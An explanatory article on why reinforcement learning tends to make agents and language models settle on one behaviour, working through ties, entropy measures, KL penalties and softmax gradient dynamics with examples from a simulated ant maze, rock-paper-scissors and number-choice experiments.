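# Does rewarding a single best answer make learned agents behave narrowly?

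## Reward, policy and what counts as narrow behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Engineers use it to make simulated robots run, build chess engines and improve language models at mathematics. Many of these tasks have more than one good solution, or mode. A simulated humanoid can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself, as Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*. Standard algorithms nevertheless look for a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, and the trained agent often settles on one mode and drops the others, which researchers call mode collapse.

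They disagree about its cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to expected return, the quantity that standard training maximises. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) attributes it partly to the network, because most robot-control policies output either one action or a bell curve around one action and so cannot represent two distinct behaviours. To tell which cause applies to a given agent, we need some vocabulary and a more careful use of the word "narrow" than is usual.

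### An ant, an obstacle and a reward

The "ant" used in robotics benchmarks is a simulated four-legged robot, 75 cm tall. In a walled space with a goal on the far side and a block in the middle, it can pass the block on the left or on the right.

The ant's state at each moment consists of the position of its body, the angles of its joints and the speed of each part. The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the manual page for a standard version of the robot, lists 105 numbers that describe the state to the agent. An action consists of eight numbers, one for the torque at each leg joint. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, the agent in the maze version picks a new action 20 times a second, and by default the reward is 1 when the ant comes within half a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. The policy turns states into actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or assign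 probabilities to actions and draw one.

The return is the total reward of one attempt, and the expected return is the average over many attempts with the same policy. Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.99^17 = 0.84 to one that needs 17. So if the left route is two steps shorter, going left is strictly better, even though the ant gets the same reward for arriving by either route.

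The training objective is the whole quantity that a training run maximises, and it often includes terms besides the reward. Designers may add an entropy bonus, which raises the objective when the policy acts more randomly, or a KL penalty, which lowers it as the policy moves further from a reference policy. The 2024 ant experiments used a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, because a reward of 0 everywhere except at the goal gives an agent very little to learn from early in training.

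The phrase "one best answer" covers two different cases here. If the left route is shorter, the task has a unique optimum, and an ant that always goes left is simply right. If the routes are equally long, they tie. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, study a miniature tie with three actions, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. The expected return is then

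$$p_A \cdot 1 + p_B \cdot 1 + p_C \cdot 0 = 1 - p_C,$$

so every policy that never picks C scores exactly 1. That includes always A, always B, a fair coin between them and a 90/10 split. If training on this problem reliably ends at "always A" or "always B", the reward alone can't explain why, because it gives the fair coin the same score.

Small differences easily break exact ties, though. In the 2024 maze, the ant's starting position varies at random, and with a discount factor of 0.99, even a slightly shorter side gives a higher return. Real tasks contain many such near-ties, in which the second-best mode earns almost as much as the best.

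### Three kinds of narrowness

People who call an agent narrow may mean any of three things:

- *Repetition*: put the trained ant on the same spot a hundred times and it goes left a hundred times.
- *Agreement between runs*: train ten ants from scratch, changing only the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and all ten go left.
- *Rigidity*: move the start or block the left passage, and the ant still goes left.

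These come apart. Here are four possible ants, each the product of ten training runs:

| What the ant does | Same start, many attempts | Across ten runs | New start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes left, in every run | repeats | agree | rigid |
| Takes whichever side its own run found first | repeats | differ | rigid |
| Takes the shorter side | repeats | agree | adapts |
| Tosses a fair coin at the start | varies | agree | rigid |

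In the last row, all ten runs end with the same behaviour, a fair coin toss. The toss doesn't depend on the starting position, so the runs haven't adapted to it.

*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* reports roughly what the second row describes. With simpler methods, the side the ant happens to explore first determines its final route. The experiment counted the distinct routes each trained agent used over 20 attempts. Agents trained with TD3 and SAC (two standard algorithms) and DIPO (an earlier method with a more flexible network) each used one route. An agent trained with DDiffPG, the paper's own method, used two.

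A count of two does not show that an ant varies its route from a given start, because the starting position changed between attempts. An ant that always takes the shorter side would also score two, and the paper describes the DDiffPG ant as choosing the shorter route for its position. The count of one is more informative, because an ant that takes the same side from every start is both repetitive and rigid.

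It isn't necessarily a worse ant. The TD3 agent reached the goal every time, in 59 steps on average; the DDiffPG agent also reached it every time, in 76. Rigidity became expensive only when the experimenters dropped new obstacles into the maze at random. The TD3, SAC and DIPO agents then succeeded in 45% to 50% of attempts and otherwise stood stuck in front of the obstacle, while DDiffPG succeeded in all of them. (It had help from a small planner that switched to another route after the ant had stood still for ten steps. The other agents had no second route for a planner to switch to.)

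Pooling data from different situations can also make a repetitive agent look varied. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a method for testing a hockey video game by training agents to score, one after another. A new agent gets no reward for shots taken within 2 metres of an earlier agent's average shooting position. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that shoots from two spots more than 4 metres apart, using each half of the time. Its starting position determines which spot it uses, and from any one start it does the same thing every time. Its average shooting position lies between the two spots, more than 2 metres from either, so the next agent can learn the same behaviour without losing any reward.

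A group of policies can also be varied even if each policy repeats the same behaviour. Hedayatian and colleagues, for example, train a group of policies together and reward each for behaving differently from its neighbours.

### Counting options with entropy

The usual measure of variety is entropy. If a policy picks option *i* with probability $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

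A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits. One that chooses among twenty chess moves with equal probability has log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and one that splits 90/10 between two options has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into an effective number of options, 2 to the power of the entropy. The twenty equal moves come out as 20, as they should. The 90/10 split comes out as 1.38, closer to one option than to two. Ecologists count species in the same way: in *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, a community with an effective number of *u* is as diverse as an idealised one with *u* equally common species. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, apply the idea to the solution methods of language models. (They use natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which gives the same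 number.)

The result depends on what one counts as an option. Effective numbers of this kind don't measure how different the options are, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* treats separately as disparity. An ant that splits evenly between left and right scores 1 bit. An ant that always goes left but splits evenly between a tight path and a slightly wider one also scores 1 bit if the experimenter counts those as two options. In the 2024 maze experiments, a clustering program grouped the ant's paths by the distance between them, using a cut-off the experimenters set. Two different gaits along the same path would have counted as one mode, a limitation stated in the paper.

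More seriously, training software usually reports the entropy of single actions, or of single tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), when the question is about whole outcomes. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists policy entropy among the most fundamental measures of behavioural diversity but warns that extra randomness does not guarantee meaningful variety.

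For example, suppose the ant needs 75 decisions to reach the goal. At each one it picks randomly between two equally effective leg movements, and it always passes on the left. Its action entropy is 1 bit per decision, or 75 bits in all, and its route entropy is 0. A second ant tosses a coin at the first step to choose left or right, then acts deterministically. Its action entropy averages 1/75, or about 0.013, bits per decision, which would look like total collapse on a training chart, but its route entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two routes.

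A reader commenting on Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post about language models trained on human feedback, raised the same worry about text. A model's stories may take many different turns, with high entropy at each word, yet all end in a wedding party. The commenter compares this to a grandmaster facing a mediocre player, where many moves are equally good and all lead to the same win.

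Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, give the clearest demonstration, using image generators. Their models build a picture out of noise in many small steps. At each step the network sets the centre of a bell curve, a preset schedule sets its width, and the program draws the next version of the picture from that curve. The curve's entropy depends only on its width and the number of dimensions, so training can't change it. It stayed constant while the finished pictures grew more alike. Similarly, if an ant's joints received a fixed amount of random noise, a chart of its policy entropy during training would stay flat even if its behaviour narrowed.

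For cases where each attempt belongs to exactly one mode, the two levels add up:

$$H(\text{attempt}) = H(\text{mode}) + H(\text{attempt} \mid \text{mode}).$$

The first term on the right is variety between modes and the second is variety within them. Yu and colleagues use this identity for correct, validly reasoned answers to mathematics problems. They also split the total by success and failure. With $p_+$ the chance of a correct answer and $p_-$ the chance of a wrong one,

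$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{success or failure}) + p_+ H(\text{answer} \mid \text{correct}) + p_- H(\text{answer} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Total entropy can fall because a model has lost valid methods or because it has stopped making mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because average token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones for all 12 models for which Yu and colleagues show the comparison.

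### Four candidate causes

If a trained ant is narrow in one of the three ways, there are four places to look for the cause, and each needs a different experiment.

The reward may cause narrow behaviour, most obviously because one route earns more than the others. An experimenter can test this by changing only the reward. The Farama maze includes an alternative reward, the negative of the ant's distance from the goal, which the ant receives throughout the attempt instead of only at the end.

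The terms added to the objective may be responsible. An entropy bonus encourages variety, while a KL penalty can keep an ant going left if the reference policy goes left. In this case, the experimenter keeps the reward fixed and varies the size of the added term. The bonus is worth distinguishing from the reward, because the reward defines the task and the bonus is a choice about how to train for it. GX-Chen and colleagues instead describe entropy and diversity bonuses as modifications to the reward function, which is mathematically fair.

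The learning process is how training gets from the first policy to the last, including how the agent explores, what it finds first and how the update rule uses that experience. For example, an ant that first succeeds on the left assigns a higher value to the actions that led there, so it goes left more often and gathers more experience on that side. An experiment can isolate this cause by changing the exploration or the update rule while keeping the reward, the added terms and the network fixed.

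The comparison between DIPO and DDiffPG comes close to such a test. Both use a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can in principle represent several separate actions. Both learn from the same 0-or-1 reward and novelty bonus, but DIPO ended with one route and DDiffPG with two. This suggests that the difference comes from the learning process, though DDiffPG changes several things at once. It keeps a separate value estimate for each route, mixes the routes in every training batch, and gives the network an extra input that can specify which route to take.

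Finally, there is the policy architecture, which is the form of the network and its output. A Gaussian policy draws each action from one bell curve. If steering left and steering right are both good, a curve centred between them sends the ant into the block, so the policy has to commit to one side. Testing the effect of the architecture requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Comparing SAC, which uses a Gaussian policy, with DDiffPG would not isolate that effect, because they differ in both the network and the learning process, and either could explain the second route.

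Some experiments fit more than one of these categories. Sinha and colleagues compare methods on a grid with several equally rewarding corners, using identical architectures, optimisation settings and sampling budgets, so the architecture cannot explain a difference between the methods. Their own method divides the reward for each outcome by how often the policy currently reaches it. They present this as a correction to the objective, but it could equally be classed as a change to the learning process, since the task's reward stays the same and only the weight of each update changes.

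The measurement also has to stay fixed, with the same starting positions, number of attempts and rule for sorting attempts into modes. One run per condition is rarely enough. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards with three seeds each. A behavioural score was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one reward and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. The spread between seeds was larger than the difference between the rewards, so an experimenter with one run of each could have found either reward ahead. Yu and colleagues rightly held the data, optimiser and sampling fixed across six training objectives at each model size, but they used a single seed, so small differences among the six may be luck.

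## What the best policy looks like under a given reward

We can work out which policy scores highest on a training objective without training anything. If that policy is narrow, training that works perfectly will produce a narrow agent. If varied policies score just as well but the trained agent is still narrow, the cause must be the learning process or the architecture.

### Why a single action is always good enough

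Start with one decision. A policy picks option *i* with probability $p_i$ and earns $r_i$, so its expected return is

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i.$$

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its options, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A policy that always picks the best option therefore does at least as well as any other. In the maze example with a discount factor of 0.99, the left route was worth 0.860 and the right route 0.843. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 0.852, going left 90% of the time earns 0.858, and always going left earns 0.860. The return rises linearly with the probability of going left, so it is highest when the policy always goes left.

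With many decisions, the probability of a whole path is a product of action probabilities, and the return is no longer linear in all of them together. The argument still works one decision at a time, starting from the end. At the last decision each action has a known average reward, so one action is best. With that choice settled, each action at the decision before also has a known value, namely its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. A policy's return is again an average of these values, and again one action is best. Repeating this back to the start gives one action for every state, and no randomised policy earns more. (For tasks with no fixed end, a similar argument works if there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1.)

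When several actions tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal, as in the earlier three-action example. The same holds at each state of a longer task, so an ant facing several forks with equally good branches could choose at random at each one without reducing its expected reward. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but when actions tie, infinitely many stochastic policies are equally good.

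### A common slip about ties

The existence of an optimal policy that always gives one answer does not imply that every optimal policy does. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) draw this inference in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a language model's answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. They state as a proposition that, without an entropy term, any policy with the highest expected accuracy gives probability 1 to a single response.

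That is false whenever a problem has two correct responses. A policy that gives each of them half the time has an expected accuracy of 1, the highest possible. The short proof relies on a linear programming theorem, which guarantees that a linear function on a flat-sided region reaches its maximum at some corner. The corners here are the deterministic policies. But the theorem doesn't rule out maxima elsewhere, and when corners tie, the whole edge or face between them is optimal. The longer proof in the appendix correctly shows that every distribution over correct responses reaches the same optimal value, but then restricts its conclusion to optima at a corner, which are deterministic by definition.

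This exception is common. A "response" here is the whole text, including the reasoning, so two wordings of the same solution count as two responses. Almost any problem the model can solve therefore has a vast number of correct responses, all earning a reward of 1.

Ma and colleagues did observe the overconfidence they set out to explain. When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They trained it without a KL penalty, which would have held the model near its starting point. But the proposition can't explain the change, because varied correct answers would have scored just as well. Winner-take-all learning, in which an answer that becomes more likely than the others early in training keeps gaining probability, is a better candidate.

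### When the best policy has to randomise

The argument for a deterministic optimum depends on the policy seeing the full state and on nobody adapting to it. Otherwise, the best policy may need to be random.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why an opponent matters. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose the opponent knows the agent's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, $(r, p, s)$. The agent's expected score is

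- $p - s$ if the opponent plays rock,
- $s - r$ if the opponent plays paper,
- $r - p$ if the opponent plays scissors.

These three numbers add up to zero, so the lowest of them is at most zero, and it equals zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$. Any other policy loses on average to an opponent who exploits it. An agent that always plays rock loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper, and one that plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors loses an average of 0.25 per game to the same opponent.

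A player needs to randomize in rock-paper-scissors only if the opponent can adapt. Against someone who plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors and never changes, always playing paper earns 0.25 per game, and no mixture earns more. This is because the return against a fixed opponent is linear in the probabilities of the player's moves. The return against the opponent's best reply is the lowest of three linear functions, which can be highest at a mixture of moves. Chess doesn't require randomness because the players take turns and see the whole board, so working backwards from the end of the game gives a perfect move in every position.

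Hidden state can also make random actions worthwhile. Suppose an ant starts at a random end of a short corridor, with the goal in the middle, one step from either end. The ant can't sense which end it is at and has no memory. If it always goes left, it reaches the goal from the right end but pushes against the wall forever from the left end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that policy's expected return is 0.495. An ant that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the goal from either end in two steps on average, and its expected return is 0.980.

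An ant that remembers what it has tried doesn't need to choose at random. It can go left first, then right if that fails, for an expected return of 0.985. So hidden state makes randomising necessary only when the policy can't make full use of what the agent has already seen.

### Is a single best answer a flaw in the objective?

A deterministic optimum seems harmless for a robot in a maze, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that it is a serious flaw for language models. A language model starts out as a broad distribution over texts. If training maximises expected reward alone, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

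They distinguish collapse from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a wrong reward. Poor exploration can make collapse worse, but even if training sampled every possible text equally often, the optimal policy would still produce only the top-scoring one. A wrong reward isn't the root cause either. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text really were the best, they say, we wouldn't want the model to write only that text.

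The mathematical argument is correct whenever one text scores strictly higher than all others. This is usually true when a neural network supplies the reward, because its decimal scores rarely tie. When a program gives only ones and zeros, texts usually tie for the highest score, so Korbak and colleagues go too far in describing the optimum as having minimal entropy. They also cite earlier studies, on tasks from translation to code generation, in which training for reward made text less fluent and less varied. These studies support their diagnosis less strongly than the mathematics does, because limited exploration and imperfect rewards could also have contributed to the results.

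Some readers objected that in control problems we want one best action per situation, and that if variety is valuable, it belongs in the objective. Someone who wants ten different drafts could reward the set of ten for its variety, or reward each draft for being good given the earlier ones, and the best policy would then produce different drafts. On this view, keeping a model close to its original distribution is a roundabout way to get variety, because there is no reason to treat a model trained on web text as the right standard for how varied ten drafts should be.

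Korbak and colleagues address part of this objection in a footnote. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output, but argue that the full distribution is still useful. It shows how uncertain the model is, and larger models' uncertainty estimates tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It also leads to better answers, because the most probable output is often poor and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it.

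If a model gives 60% probability to one diagnosis and 40% to another, the policy with the highest expected accuracy gives the first diagnosis every time, and its output probabilities no longer show the doubt. But a model can record doubt in other ways. Ma and colleagues had their model write a confidence figure after each answer and rewarded the figure separately. The model matched the average accuracy of ordinary RLVR on five mathematics benchmarks, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training. Calibration therefore doesn't require varied answers, although this method benefits from them because one of its training signals is the share of correct answers among eight samples, which reveals little about uncertainty if all eight are the same.

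The two sides are closer than they seem, because the KL penalty that Korbak and colleagues defend is itself an addition to the objective. They still disagree about whether the original model is a good one to stay close to. Staying close is more attractive when the reward is unreliable, because it gives the trained model less room to exploit the reward's mistakes.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

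The KL penalty changes the optimum in a precise way. Call the reference policy's probabilities $q_i$ and the weight of the penalty $\beta$. With natural logarithms, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

To find its maximum, write each reward as $r_i = \beta \ln e^{r_i/\beta}$ and combine the two sums:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i e^{r_i/\beta}}.$$

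The terms $q_i e^{r_i/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total $Z$ to get a proper distribution, $p^*_i = q_i e^{r_i/\beta}/Z$. As in the derivation in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), substituting this gives

$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p^*_i}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the only optimal policy is $p^*$, which gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

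In this example, options A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows their optimal probabilities.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.572, 0.343, 0.084 | 0.625, 0.375, 0.000 | 0.625, 0.375, 0.000 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.548, 0.363, 0.089 | 0.380, 0.620, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 |

When A and B tie, their ratio stays at 5:3 for every value of β. A weaker penalty removes C but doesn't shift probability between A and B. With no penalty, however, every split between A and B is optimal.

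When A earns slightly less than B, the optimal policy depends heavily on β. At β = 1 it still favours A, because the reference does. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.196, and at β = 0.1 B leads by 0.62 to 0.38. At β = 0.01 A's probability is about 1 in 13,000. Under this penalty, every option with a positive reference probability keeps some probability, but a hundred samples would almost certainly not include A. A KL penalty can therefore preserve variety, as Korbak and colleagues say it does, but only if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that the penalty needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

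The tied case has a weakness too. The formula for $J$ implies that a policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from $p^*$. In the tied example, a policy that always picks A loses 0.47β. With β = 0.001, that is less than 0.0005 on a task where success earns 1. The optimum is unique, but the objective is almost flat around it, so small errors in training could easily outweigh the difference.

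### The entropy bonus as a special case

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If there are *n* options and the reference gives each a probability of 1/*n*, the divergence from it is $\ln n - H(p)$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy in natural units. Because $\ln n$ is constant, penalising this divergence has the same effect as rewarding entropy. The reference probabilities are all equal, so they cancel, and the optimal policy gives option *i* a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. This distribution appears in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) as the "exponentiated payoff distribution", and soft Q-learning, a robot-control algorithm, is also designed to learn it.

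If answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the best policy with an entropy bonus chooses A and B equally often, whatever the original policy preferred. The bonus does much less to keep A likely when A's reward is slightly lower than B's. With rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, the best policy chooses A 27% of the time when the bonus has weight β = 0.1, and about once in 22,000 times when β = 0.01.

With both a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η, the optimal probability of option $i$ is proportional to $q_i^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} e^{r_i/(\beta+\eta)}$. If the weights are equal, the tied options split about 56:44, which is between the 5:3 split under the KL penalty alone and the even split under the entropy bonus alone.

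A policy that splits evenly between options can still favor one mode over another. If an ant can pass an obstacle by 30 equally good paths on the left and 10 on the right, the entropy bonus makes all 40 paths equally likely, so the ant goes left 75% of the time.

### Why both kinds of KL penalty can concentrate

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a separate paper from the one with the three-action tie, use the KL optimum to explain why reinforcement learning so often narrows language models. Their main tool is the ratio of two options' probabilities at the optimum:

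$$\ln\frac{p^*_1}{p^*_2} = \ln\frac{q_1}{q_2} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}.$$

They conclude that if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer that earns 0.1 more is $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than 10⁴³. They also conclude that if two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, so an answer that the reference model rarely gave remains rare relative to others with the same reward.

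A simulation with 100 options tested the formula. Two options had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, and the reference policy strongly favoured the one with reward 0.75. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from one to the other at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the trained policy's preference switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A flexible policy can match all the peaks of a target distribution under either direction of the KL divergence, so its range of outputs depends on whether the target has several peaks. The penalty discussed so far is the "reverse" divergence, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The "forward" divergence averages over the reference's outputs, so it penalises a policy for dropping things that the reference would produce. Many researchers had suspected that the direction caused narrow behaviour, because reverse KL is usually thought to concentrate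 a policy on one peak and forward KL to make it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks.

Under a forward penalty, the optimum is

$$p_i = \frac{\beta q_i}{\Lambda - r_i},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This holds if the reference gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward.) If two answers earn the same reward, the denominators are equal and the ratio again comes from the reference. If the rewards differ and β is small, Λ sits just above the highest reward, and the best answer takes most of the probability because its denominator is tiny.

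The policy concentrates less sharply under the forward penalty, though. In the example with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, A's probability is 4.8% at β = 0.01 and 0.5% at β = 0.001. Under the reverse penalty, it is 1 in 13,000 at β = 0.01 and effectively zero at β = 0.001. So the direction of the divergence can matter when answers nearly tie, even if neither direction guarantees variety.

Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, put more weight on which divergence is used. Models trained with their preferred divergences did better on mathematics and database-query problems, both on the first attempt and when one correct answer in several attempts was enough. Their method also trains on samples from the initial model, which keeps its old solutions in the training data. This could change how the model learns as well as which policy is optimal.

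The revised conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists low β and equal verifiable rewards as common settings in which the objective causes collapse. This claim is too strong for equal rewards. If the reference gives two correct answers in a ratio of 5:3, the optimum does too, and I wouldn't call that collapse. The optimum is narrow only if the reference already strongly prefers one correct answer, in which case the objective preserves the narrowness but doesn't cause it.

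### Rescaling the reward

Under the ratio formula, two answers are equally likely at the optimum if their difference in reward exactly offsets their difference in reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

The designer first sets a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch of sampled answers, the program finds the good answer with the highest reference probability, called the anchor. Every other good answer *y* then receives the reward

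$$r_{\text{anchor}} + \beta\,(\ln q_{\text{anchor}} - \ln q_y),$$

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Take the near-tie again, with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0, a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1. A is the anchor, and B's reward becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.951. The optimum then gives A and B half each.

B's reward fell from 1 to 0.951. MARA stops distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones in exchange for variety, so the choice of threshold depends on what the designer values. MARA is easy to use because it needs no separate measure of how different two answers are, but this also means it counts two wordings of one idea as two answers. It can only adjust the rewards of answers that the model produces during training.

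A designer can also change the reference instead of the reward. *SAGE*, a method for language models, reshapes the reference using signals such as the model's uncertainty as it reasons.

### Testing the theory on molecules, chat and a choice of two numbers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks, including drug discovery, where a language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, general drug-likeness, a limit on one chemical feature and whether software could find a way to synthesise the molecule. They compared REINVENT, a leading algorithm, with a MARA version that changed only the rewards REINVENT receives. Each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and they repeated each run with five seeds.

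MARA found somewhat more high-reward molecules than REINVENT. On the main task, it found 6,834 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, and 1,796 above 0.85, compared with 1,614. On a version that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, it found 1,235 above 0.85, compared with 1,098. The gains depended on the settings. With a different value of REINVENT's sigma parameter, MARA found fewer molecules above 0.80 than REINVENT on the restricted version, 5,353 compared with 5,544.

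MARA's molecules weren't more different from one another than REINVENT's. On the main task, MARA produced 59 structurally dissimilar molecules scoring above 0.80, and REINVENT produced 67. That fits the theory, because MARA evens out the probabilities of individual molecules regardless of how similar they are.

The second task was open-ended chat. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on real user prompts, with another model supplying the reward. They then generated ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model.

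| Training | Test reward | Distinct answers out of ten | Semantic diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms, and RLOO is the fairer comparison because MARA was added to an algorithm of that type. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss on that measure, and the reverse version of MARA made no clear difference either. The forward version did better, producing 4.62 distinct answers compared with 3.88. None of the trained models matched the original model's semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers' meanings are.

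The last task was the simplest and is the most informative about the cause of collapse. The experimenters asked Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the two answers were exactly tied. They trained the model with a range of values of β and several seeds, and most runs reached nearly the full reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run produced only one of the numbers by the end. Most settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

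Because MARA changes only the reward, its success shows that moving the optimum can preserve variety. But the optimum doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs, which by the paper's formula should have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The paper reports only that 1 was likelier, not the ratio. If the ratio was 99:1, a policy that always outputs 1 is nearly optimal. If it was 80:20, the optimal policy still outputs 2 a fifth of the time, but never outputting 2 lowers the objective by only 0.22β, or about 0.0002 when β is 0.001.

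The runs that settled on 2 are harder to explain because they moved away from the optimum during training. For any given β, the optimum is the same for every seed and always favours 1.

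## How training picks one answer among equals

Some runs in the experiment on choosing a number settled on 2. The optimum can't explain why, so the explanation must be in the steps that training took.

### One step of training

A network that chooses among options usually gives each one a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

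Policy-gradient methods move each logit in proportion to how much the expected return would rise if that logit went up slightly. Raising $z_i$ increases $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at a rate of $p_i p_k$. The effect on the expected return $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The part in brackets is the option's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. So each logit moves at a speed equal to the option's probability times its advantage. Here is one step for a policy with an average reward of 0.7:

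| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.21 |

A and B are equally good, but A's logit rises faster because A was already more likely. In a hundred attempts, the policy picks A about 40 times and B about 30, and each success makes the chosen option more likely. After an update with a step size of 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.441, 0.321 and 0.238. Both correct options have gained probability from C, and the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 1.33 to 1.37.

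Sinha and colleagues state this as a theorem about the ratio of two probabilities. With $a_i$ for the advantage of option *i*,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

They conclude that collapse is inevitable for a softmax policy trained on expected return, even with perfect exploration and no noise.

### How far the lead grows

The equation is correct, but with equal rewards the push weakens as the policy improves. If A and B both earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the advantage of each equals the policy's error rate. Once the policy stops making mistakes, that advantage is zero and the split between A and B stops changing.

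Whether A takes over therefore depends on how much its lead grows before the errors run out. Following the example above with very small steps gives this:

| Wrong answers | A's share of the correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 30% (start) | 57% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 94% |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly nine times as long as the one before. In this example, the ratio eventually grows only as fast as the square root of training time, though Sinha and colleagues describe its growth as exponential. If training stopped at 99% accuracy, the policy would still give B more than a quarter of the time.

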